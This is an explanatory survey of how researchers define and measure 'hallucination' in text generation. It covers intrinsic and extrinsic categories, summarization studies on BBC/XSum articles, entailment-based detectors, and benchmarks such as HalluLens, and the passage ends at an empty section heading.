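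The term "hallucination" entered research on text generation by more than one route. Koehn and Knowles warned in 2017 that "hallucinated content" would mislead users of neural translation, but did not define the term. Reiter wrote his post after a conference on text generation where the word had come up several times. He described hallucination as a well-known problem in image captioning that other neural text generators evidently shared. He wondered whether neural translation systems hallucinated at all, since BLEU scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements of translation. A reader living in Denmark replied that Google's system constantly changed prices in Danish kroner to Swedish or Norwegian currency.

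The approving sense remained in use. Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended tasks such as story writing require a model to hallucinate, though they treat hallucination in summaries as something to measure and explain. Newspapers took up the word after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new meaning in 2023. For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched research databases for the term in autumn 2023 and had to exclude papers on face hallucination and on people who hear voices.

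### Objections to the word

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. The same year, Kees van Deemter tried to bring order to the rival classifications of hallucination and omission in data-to-text generation by restating them in logic.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) keeps the term and defines it without reference to fluency. It requires anyone who reports a hallucination to first specify what counts as the truth, what information the model could see, and which takes priority when the two conflict. For example, if a source wrongly puts Canberra on the coast, a model that corrects the error is hallucinating when it translates the source, but not when it answers a geography question.

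Others object to the comparison with a human mind. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and a text generator has no perceptions. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has complained that the word also makes plain errors sound like quirks. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text likewise seems natural and well grounded. This reasoning fits the line about souls but not "Sughum gravecorn", which their definition also covers. The comparison is also loose because a fluent mistranslation deceives its reader, whereas people are deceived by their own hallucinations.

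Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that people give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. The term suits "police stabbed him" rather well, because the German verb was new to the system. Kim and colleagues consider it too narrow as a general term, because it implies that the knowledge is missing or out of reach, and models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly when the wording changes. They cite a survey of researchers in which about 40 per cent preferred "fabrication".

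Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024, borrowing it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a similar philosophical argument, that the model does not misperceive anything, because truth plays no part in what it does. This fits a chatbot that answers from internal knowledge better than it fits a translation system. A translator has to keep the source's mistakes, so indifference to whether the source is true is part of the job. "Take heed of your own souls" was a bad translation because it did not follow the German.

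## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination when there is a source

When an output has a source, researchers usually sort its hallucinations into two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic. The terms come from a 2020 study of news summaries and have since spread to translation, dialogue and data-to-text generation. As they spread, researchers began using a second definition that conflicts with the first. Some hallucinations, even some that researchers use as examples to explain the terms, are intrinsic under one definition and extrinsic under the other.

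### Where the content came from, and how it relates to the source

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where their content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination uses terms or concepts from the source but misrepresents them. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source and cannot be inferred from it.

The main example in Maynez and colleagues' paper is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for London mayor. In one system's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor. The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so it is extrinsic. It may have come from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time. Another system's summary included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan, as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, and the office of mayor, but it does not say that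 he had ever held the office. Maynez and colleagues therefore call this hallucination intrinsic.

Ji and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

Research on textual entailment, also called natural language inference, already had a vocabulary for this. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, meaning that anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. It may also contradict the hypothesis, or it may do neither, in which case it is neutral. With the source as the premise and a claim from the output as the hypothesis, the 2022 definition looks like this:

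| The source | The claim is |
|---|---|
| entails the claim | faithful |
| contradicts the claim | an intrinsic hallucination |
| is neutral towards the claim | an extrinsic hallucination |

The second definition seems to have begun as a paraphrase of the first. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) described intrinsic errors as facts that the source contradicts and extrinsic errors as facts that it neither supports nor contradicts. They said that their intrinsic errors were what Maynez and colleagues called intrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues cite both papers for their categories. In their chapter on summarization, they adopt the 2020 description of a hallucinated summary, then define intrinsic hallucination as contradiction in the next sentence.

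### Examples that change category

The two definitions often agree, which may be why the change attracted little attention. A system that scrambles the source's facts tends to contradict the source, and a system that adds a new fact tends to add something the source doesn't address. But where a hallucination's content comes from and whether it contradicts the source are separate questions, so four combinations are possible.

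| | The source contradicts it | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the source's terms | Goldsmith "elected as the new mayor of London" | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" |
| Adds a new term | "Nigel Goldsmith"; the first Ebola vaccine "approved in 2021" | the "2016" London mayoral election |

The definitions agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The claim that Goldsmith was elected mayor is intrinsic under both, because it misuses the article's terms and contradicts the article's description of him as a candidate. The year 2016 is extrinsic under both, because the article doesn't give the year of the election or rule out 2016.

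"Nigel" is extrinsic under the 2020 definition because it is new, but intrinsic under the 2022 definition because the article gives Goldsmith's first name as Zac. The name contradicts the article only if "Nigel Goldsmith" is meant to be the same man. If he were somebody else, the article would contain nothing about him. Ji and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they label "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" an intrinsic hallucination in the translation of a Chinese sentence about Michael going to a bookstore. The translation contradicts its source only if "Jerry" and "Michael" refer to the same person.

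The claim that Khan had been mayor is the opposite case. The article calls Boris Johnson the current mayor and says he is finishing his second term, but doesn't say who came before him. Khan had not been mayor, but nobody could establish that from the article alone. The claim counts as intrinsic because of its origin, but as extrinsic because the article neither supports nor contradicts it.

The vaccine example is Ji and colleagues' standard illustration of an intrinsic hallucination. The source says that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. The error fits their definition because it contradicts the source. Under the 2020 definition, however, the date is extrinsic because 2021 appears nowhere in the source. Maynez and colleagues also label "Nigel" extrinsic, although it could be said to misrepresent the article's information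 about Goldsmith's name, so it would be inconsistent to call the date intrinsic because it misrepresents the information about the approval.

Huang and colleagues illustrate intrinsic errors with an example that is extrinsic under their own definition. They say that intrinsic errors usually mix up parts of different facts, as when "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football." becomes "Jenny likes playing football". The source doesn't contradict this, because Jenny may like both.

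Some misleading texts fit neither category. Reiter describes a basketball report saying that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The data support each statement on its own, but most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count any statement that misleads readers in this way as a hallucination.

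Defining hallucinations by their origin may be more useful for repairing a system. Maynez and colleagues suspect that intrinsic errors arise when a model represents the document poorly, and extrinsic ones when its decoder behaves like an open-ended language model. Defining them by their logical relation to the source may be more useful for checking an output, because a reader can reject a contradiction using the source alone but has to look up an unmentioned claim elsewhere.

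Both definitions remain in use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* describes the contradiction version as the one that became standard, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, repeats it. Summarization research has often kept the older version. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), for instance, separates words a model misrepresents from words it introduces. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) also uses the older version and reports extrinsic errors in 58.8 per cent of a set of BBC summaries and intrinsic errors in 22.0 per cent. Readers can infer little from those figures about how many summaries contradicted their articles. Since 2025, some researchers have also used "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for a third distinction, involving a model's training data.

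### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues published their 2020 definition with an experiment on 500 articles drawn at random from the test set of XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They collected five summaries of each article, four from neural systems and one by the BBC journalist who wrote the article.

The systems date from 2017 to 2020. PtGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article. TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also received information about the article's topics. TranS2S used the Transformer design, which underlies today's language models, and was trained only on XSum. BertS2S had the same design but started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text. The researchers left out a fifth system, built on GPT, because its ROUGE scores were poor.

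Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article. They marked every span of words that the article didn't support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three gave at least one word the same label, so the results are more likely to understate hallucination than overstate it.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Faithful or true (%) |
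|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

Depending on the system, 73.1 to 79.3 per cent of summaries contained a hallucination, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic. PtGen, which can copy words from the source, had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination but the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination, because a system can copy the right words and still combine them wrongly. BertS2S, the only one of the four systems to start from a pretrained language model, produced the most faithful summaries.

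The annotators agreed fairly well. Their labels for individual words had a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.91. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. When their figures for the four systems are pooled, all three annotators accepted as true only about 6 per cent of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination. For BertS2S, the figure was about 10 per cent.

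These percentages describe whole summaries, although the paper sometimes treats them as percentages of hallucinations. A summary counted as false if it added even one false detail. For example, the excluded GPT system's summary would count as false because it attributed the campaign to a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who doesn't exist, although it correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016. The share of individual additions that were false could therefore have been well below 90 per cent.

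The rates are also out of date. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked crowd workers to judge whether summaries of 100 XSum articles were faithful. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, trained further to follow requests, scored 0.97 out of 1. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that summarization is now a less challenging test for many advanced models.

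### Why the journalists' summaries failed

Overall, 76.9 per cent of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations, a higher share than for PtGen or BertS2S. Zhang and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern, with the XSum reference summaries scoring 0.37 for faithfulness.

BBC journalists didn't necessarily invent the unsupported details found in three-quarters of XSum's summaries. Each summary is the sentence that introduces the article, where journalists often put a full name, a job title or a place that they don't repeat. XSum's creators removed that sentence and used the rest of the article as the source, which left some of the summary's details without support. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

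A high hallucination rate in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean that a summary would mislead anyone, because the rate measures how far a sentence goes beyond one particular text. The rate of intrinsic hallucination is more informative. For the reference summaries it was 7.4 per cent, less than half that of any system, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap between reference summaries and their sources also affects systems trained on them, since they have to reproduce details that the source doesn't contain. Showing the instruction-tuned GPT-3 just five XSum reference summaries as examples reduced its faithfulness score from 0.97 to 0.77.

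As models improved, researchers again compared their summaries with those written by people. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, found fewer extrinsic hallucinations in summaries by large language models than in human-written ones, and suggested that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object that such studies usually check claims against the source alone. This method gives the same penalty to a writer who deliberately adds true background and a model that makes something up.

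Liu and colleagues compared human summaries from five collections with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models. They used four automatic methods that split a summary into individual claims and check each one against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher on all four methods, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

Their evidence for the objection is narrower. When they checked claims only against the source, the human summaries scored below the models' average in just one of the five collections, SciNews, and recovered once outside evidence counted. SciNews was also the only collection for which the models' instructions included an invitation to explain technical terms. Checking against the source alone seems unfair to human writers mainly when the task calls for explanation.

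### Entailment as a test of faithfulness

If a faithful summary is one that its source entails, a program that recognises entailment could check summaries automatically. Maynez and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on an existing collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They then gave it the BBC articles and summaries. (The paper at one point describes the summary as entailing the document, but a one-sentence summary can hardly entail a whole article, and the test makes sense only in the other direction.)

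They compared the classifier's scores with the annotators' judgements using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The advantage over ROUGE makes sense because ROUGE compares the summary with the journalist's sentence, which was itself usually unfaithful to the article. The question-answering test generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gave the same answers. It did badly because a hallucinated summary can still produce a question whose answer matches the article. For example, one summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed,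 and "coal" was the right answer.

A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, but it was enough to help choose between summaries. When the researchers picked the summary with the highest entailment score from the four systems for each document, 31.5 per cent of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for BertS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

A system could also get a perfect entailment score by always copying the article's first sentence, since an article entails every sentence it contains, even if the resulting summaries were poor. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a measure that compares the output with a reference.

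Early classifiers also had trouble with long sources. Ji and colleagues attribute much of this to training data whose premises were far shorter than a news article, and report that comparing a summary with the article's individual sentences worked better. Huang and colleagues add that classifiers tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. This is a serious weakness when an intrinsic hallucination, in the 2020 sense, consists of the source's own words in the wrong arrangement.

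A three-way entailment classifier could in principle apply the 2022 definition by labelling contradictions intrinsic and neutral claims extrinsic. The 2020 results are a reason for caution, because the classifier labelled 20.0 per cent of the journalists' sentences as contradictions, while annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4 per cent. New terms that conflicted with the article could explain part of the gap, because annotators would have called those extrinsic. Classifier errors could explain the rest, but the published figures don't separate the two. Ji and colleagues say that automatic measures usually score intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations together because they are hard to tell apart.

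Later detectors still had this difficulty. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries by ten language models, using articles chosen because their summaries divided five popular detectors, and had people label the hallucinations. True-NLI, a Google entailment model and one of the five detectors, had a balanced accuracy of 50.6 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo asked directly to judge the summary, reached 57.7 per cent. Because of how the articles were chosen, these scores don't show how detectors perform on ordinary summaries.

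Human judges need background knowledge to decide what a source entails, and an annotator who knows more will see more that seems to be entailed. In a medical example from a commenter on Reiter's post, a summary may say that a patient depends on insulin if the record mentions type 1 diabetes, but that statement needs separate support if the record mentions type 2. An annotator without medical training could easily get both cases wrong. Reiter also mentions inferences that are likely but not guaranteed, and asks whether those are hallucinations.

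### True additions

A factual hallucination is true content that the source doesn't support, such as the year 2016 in the summary about Goldsmith. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, "President Obama" is also a factual hallucination if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. They class it as intrinsic because both parts come from the article. Under the 2022 definition it would be extrinsic, since nothing in the article contradicts Obama being president.

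Under the 2022 definition, an intrinsic hallucination can be true only if the source is wrong. For example, if a source wrongly puts Canberra on the coast, a summary that correctly places it inland is an intrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* describes a test called FaithEval, in which models answer questions from passages that contradict common knowledge. The models often ignore the passage and answer with what is generally true.

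Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, but acknowledge that researchers have not reached a consensus. They argue that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarize, and that a good summary may need to suit its audience. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, make the same case with an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". A system's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps readers who don't recognise the surname.

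*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) takes the opposite position, that a summary should contain only what a reader could deduce from the original, and treats everything else as an "out of article" error. Ji and colleagues are less strict, granting that true additions can be informative, but they note that most of the literature treats such additions with caution because they cannot be checked against the source.

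A good practical argument supports the stricter view. Someone who reads only the summary will assume that everything in it comes from the article, and can't tell the correct "2016" from the nonexistent "Zac Goldwin" in the same sentence. True additions can also go out of date. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) gives annotators a separate category for additions that used to be accurate but no longer are. But a blanket ban on additions would forbid Juncker's job title, which few readers would want to lose. Allowing additions seems worth the risk when they are nearly always right, but is much harder to justify when most are wrong.

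How often added details are true depends partly on what researchers count. Cao and colleagues examined 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, another pretrained system, and labelled every name, date, number and similar item, 2,838 in all. The annotators, two of the researchers and three graduate students, agreed with a kappa of 0.81. They found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or could not be confirmed. Just over half were true, compared with about 6 per cent of whole summaries in the earlier experiment. BART was a stronger system, but the unit of measurement also matters. If a summary adds two unrelated details and each has an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time.

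The 421 bad additions are a concern because they amount to about one for every two summaries. *CLIFF* (2021), which also did not count true background knowledge as an error, found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7 per cent of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0 per cent of those by PEGASUS, another system.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector to separate the true additions from the false ones. It hides a name in the summary, such as "Jean-Claude", and computes two probabilities for it:

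prior = p(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = p(name | rest of the summary, article)

The detector relies on the assumption that if an item such as a name is wrong, reading the article will do little to make it more probable. It takes the item's probability with and without the article, along with whether the item occurs in the article, and compares these with the values for examples that people have already labelled. It correctly judged whether an item was true in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for simply checking whether the item occurred in the article. For deciding whether an item was hallucinated at all, that simple check was almost as accurate as the detector, at 92.9 per cent against 93.1. The detector never looks anything up, so a widespread misconception could presumably pass as true.

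*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* changes the categories by allowing a claim to be true, false or unknown, and counts only false claims as hallucinations. Taken literally, this definition makes an addition unknown if the source doesn't address it, so most extrinsic hallucinations would no longer count as hallucinations. An evaluator could count them again by treating the source as complete and anything it omits as false, but then "2016" would also be false.

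Bao and colleagues still count true additions as hallucinations but label them "benign" if a reader would find them acceptable. "Unwanted" hallucinations are either intrinsic, meaning that the passage contradicts them, or extrinsic, which here means both unsupported and not factual. By this definition, "2016" is no longer an extrinsic hallucination. A third label, "questionable", covers cases where people may reasonably disagree.

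Which hallucinations are counted affects which model looks best. On a set of deliberately difficult summaries, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked first of ten models when every hallucination counted, and GPT-4o ranked first when only unwanted ones did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from a tie for seventh, with at least one hallucination of any kind in 83.6 per cent of its summaries, to fourth, with at least one unwanted hallucination in 49.2 per cent.

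The finer labels were also harder to apply. On Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, agreement was 0.75 for summaries labelled either consistent with the passage or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when benign cases were counted as consistent and questionable cases formed a third group. The annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, reached these scores after discussing their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

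## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination when there is no source

When a chatbot answers a question from memory, no source document supports or contradicts its answer, so every claim in it is extrinsic under the 2022 definition. For example, if a user asks when American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and doesn't provide an article, even the correct year, 2019, is extrinsic. The 2020 definition gives the same result because none of the content can come from a source. The label therefore doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

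The question can serve as a limited source because it gives little information to check an answer against. If it asks when regulators first approved an Ebola vaccine, a reply that they never did would contradict its premise, but the incorrect answer "2021" would not.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims that neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify. This excludes true claims, but it also excludes well-known falsehoods. If a chatbot names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, any encyclopedia can refute the claim, so it is not extrinsic. It is not intrinsic either, since there is no source for it to contradict.

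### Checking answers against the world

Huang and colleagues consider the older categories a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots and replace them with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. A factuality hallucination either contradicts real-world facts, such as the claim that Edison invented the telephone, or can't be verified, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. They also include overclaims, such as the tower having started a worldwide movement for green architecture.

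A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the text the user supplied, or the rest of the output. A chatbot ignores an instruction if it answers "What is the capital of France?" when the user asked it to translate the question into Spanish. It contradicts the supplied text if it summarizes a passage that places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region and says the river begins in the mountains. It contradicts itself if it correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

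This scheme gives Edison's telephone a label again, and it is based on whether an answer is true, which is what most users want to know. But without a source, "hallucination" becomes little more than another word for a factual error. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers much of the same ground without the metaphor, using "factuality issue" to mean a model's probability of producing content inconsistent with established facts.

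Defining hallucination against the truth also allows a mathematical treatment. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, summarizes a proof that every language model must hallucinate. In the proof, a function f gives the one correct output for each input s. A model hallucinates if, at every stage i of its training, there is some input for which

hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)

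where hᵢ(s) is the model's output at that stage. The proof puts the stages and the inputs in order. It then chooses an f whose answer to the first input differs from the first stage's output, whose answer to the second input differs from the second stage's output, and so on. Every stage is then wrong about at least one input.

The proof constructs the "truth" to disagree with the model, so it does not show that the model must be wrong about any question people actually ask. The definition is also strict, since it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless f gives that as the correct output.

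### Checking answers against the training data

*HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines the second. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Under these definitions, an answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination, even if it is false.

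The researchers give two main reasons for separating hallucination from factuality in this way. First, facts change and people dispute them, whereas a model's training data and input provide a standard that does not depend on the outside world. Second, the two problems need different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it a search tool adds knowledge and so addresses factuality more directly. The second reason seems stronger, because a fixed standard is of limited use if nobody can check the model's output against it.

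Ziwei Ji, the lead author of the 2022 survey, also co-wrote *HalluLens*, which presents its definitions as redefinitions of the survey's categories for large language models. Later researchers have not always noticed the change. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) credits the training-data definition to the 2022 survey, although the survey defined extrinsic hallucinations relative to a source.

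The new definition also moves the boundary when there is a source. *HalluLens* counts content as intrinsic if the input contradicts it or merely fails to support it. The year "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith was extrinsic under both earlier definitions because the article didn't mention it, but it is intrinsic under this one. If a summary invented a campaign manager whom neither the article nor the training data mentioned, that detail would be both intrinsic and extrinsic.

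*HalluLens* cites a 2024 article by Isabelle Augenstein and others to support treating hallucination and factuality as distinct problems. But an earlier version of that work, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), uses "hallucinations" to mean factually false statements and lists two types, unfaithfulness to the input and factual incorrectness. Augenstein's slides for a 2024 talk, *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*, also list hallucinations among the problems that outdated knowledge causes, whereas *HalluLens* says that an outdated answer is not a hallucination if it matches the training data. Another survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), offers clearer support. It calls the distinction between factual errors and hallucinations crucial, while acknowledging that people sometimes use the terms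 interchangeably.

Other surveys combine the definitions. Cossio describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality". This definition includes false answers that the training data supports, which *HalluLens* excludes. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) uses "factual hallucinations" for output that contradicts real-world facts. In summarization research, the same phrase usually means a true statement that the source doesn't support.

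### Where the definitions disagree

The choice of definition makes no difference to some errors and reverses the verdict on others.

| Case | Factuality and faithfulness | Training-data definition |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the prompt dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998 | faithfulness hallucination | intrinsic hallucination |
| The model repeats a common falsehood from its training data | factuality hallucination | not a hallucination |
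| The model gives an answer that was correct when its training data ended | factuality hallucination | not a hallucination |
| The model correctly guesses something that happened after its training data ended | not a hallucination | extrinsic hallucination |
| The model describes an invented animal | factuality hallucination | extrinsic hallucination |

In Hajji and colleagues' Google example, the answer "1998" is true but contradicts the passage. They use the example to criticize the split between factuality and faithfulness, arguing that under it any factually correct output counts as faithful. But Huang and colleagues' scheme has a category for outputs that contradict the context, and their definition doesn't exempt true statements, so both schemes can handle this case.

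Whether the model should have answered "1998" is a separate question. *HalluLens* gives a similar example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where they took place "according to the doc", so "Paris" is the wrong answer. More generally, *HalluLens* leaves developers to decide whether following the input or getting the facts right matters more in their application.

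The definitions disagree more sharply about common falsehoods. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, which he improved but did not invent. They call such errors imitative falsehoods, because the model learned them from people. Under the training-data definition, these are factual errors but not hallucinations. *HalluLens* therefore reclassifies TruthfulQA, a set of questions that researchers often use to measure hallucination, as a test of factuality. According to *Conflicts in Texts*, GPT-3 was truthful on 58 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and humans on 94 per cent.

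*HalluLens* does not count content as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The web contains both the myth about the light bulb and many corrections of it, so a model trained on the web could give either answer without hallucinating under this definition. This broad exemption makes some sense for a developer trying to find out whether the data or the model is at fault, but that distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to know about light bulbs.

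The two definitions can also disagree about events after training. In *HalluLens*, a model with training data up to September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. That answer was out of date by the end of 2024, but it matched the model's training data. Huang and colleagues describe a model that, when asked about the Democratic candidate for the 2024 US presidential election, answered that Michelle Obama was running and leading in the polls. Both definitions count this invented answer as a hallucination, even if the question concerns events after the training cutoff.

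If the model had guessed the right candidate without any basis in its training data, Huang and colleagues would not call the answer a hallucination. It would still be one under the training-data definition, at least if "inconsistent" includes "absent", as it does in *HalluLens*'s examples of made-up businesses. This seems a point in favour of the training-data definition, because a model that guesses will usually be wrong the next time.

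*HalluLens* includes a request for information about *Penapis lusitanica*, an invented animal whose name its researchers assembled from the names of real species. Any description of the animal is a hallucination under both definitions, because it is false and no training text can support it. The only good reply is that the model doesn't recognize the name.

### When nobody can see the training data

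Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so an outside researcher usually cannot check whether a claim appears there. Even with access, applying the definition would be difficult, because the researcher would have to decide both what trillions of words contain and what follows from them. For example, the correct product of two long numbers may appear nowhere in the data, but a model that works it out has hardly hallucinated.

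In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models across nine subject areas and tried to trace their errors back to pretraining data. They classified the errors by whether they were present in that data, which requires having the data to search.

Most benchmarks have to use a stand-in for the training data. *HalluLens* assumes that developers train their models on Wikipedia and draws its questions from 44,754 articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as good. It estimates how often a topic appears in the training data from the article's harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other pages link to it. For topics outside the training data, it uses things that don't exist, since no data set should contain facts about them.

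*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines an extrinsic hallucination as a claim unsupported by what the model is *expected* to have seen during training. Using this expectation in place of the actual training data describes more accurately what researchers can test, although the result now depends partly on what they expect.

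Invented names are a better stand-in than Wikipedia because they work for any model, whatever its training data. *HalluLens* counts an answer that differs from the Wikipedia article as a hallucination, even if another web page in the training data supports it. The benchmark therefore cannot apply its own rule that support from any part of the training data is enough. In practice, its Wikipedia questions test factuality on settled topics, with refusals scored separately. The paper itself says that developers could adapt some factuality tests, such as SimpleQA, by choosing suitable questions and counting refusals.

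### How often models answer wrongly from memory

The main *HalluLens* test has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes a new set for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on the questions. Another model classifies each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal. In checks on samples, about 97 per cent of the automatically written reference answers were right, and the classifications were about 96 per cent accurate.

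The hallucination rate in this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempts. A model can lower it by refusing whenever it is unsure, so *HalluLens* reports refusals too. The three figures are related by

share correct = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − hallucination rate)

GPT-4o, for example, refused 4 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 45 per cent of the rest, so it answered about 53 per cent of all the questions correctly (0.96 × 0.55). The table gives results for six of the 13 models. The share of all questions that each model got wrong was calculated from the published figures. The last column comes from a separate test on invented names.

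| Model | Refused (%) | Wrong, of questions attempted (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Correct, of all questions (%) | Treated invented things as real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 27 | 12 | 32 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 56 | 24 | 19 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 43 | 53 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 81 | 75 | 17 | 86 |

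These results are more useful for showing how much a ranking depends on the measure than for estimating the rates to expect from a chatbot in late 2026, because all 13 models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them. Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers per hundred questions, but only because it refused to answer most questions. When it did answer, it was wrong almost half the time. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but also more than five times as many wrong ones as Llama 3.1 8B.

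The questions are also harder than most of what people ask. *HalluLens* took equal numbers of questions from ten levels of difficulty, including questions about obscure articles that few other pages link to, and the models generally did worse on the obscure ones.

To test longer answers, *HalluLens* asked 250 questions that need at least a paragraph, such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. It split each reply into separate claims and looked for support in Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 71 per cent of GPT-4o's claims, the highest share, and 38 per cent of Mistral Nemo's, the lowest. The automatic verdicts matched human ones in 76.8 per cent of cases, so small differences between models mean little.

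In the test on invented names, GPT-4o treated 66 per cent of made-up animals, plants, bacteria and medicines as real, but only 19 per cent of made-up businesses, events and products. The researchers built the scientific and medical names by recombining parts of real ones, which may have made them more convincing than names generated by a language model. The overall rate for invented names therefore depends heavily on the mix of types in the test.

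### Whether the two types need different detectors

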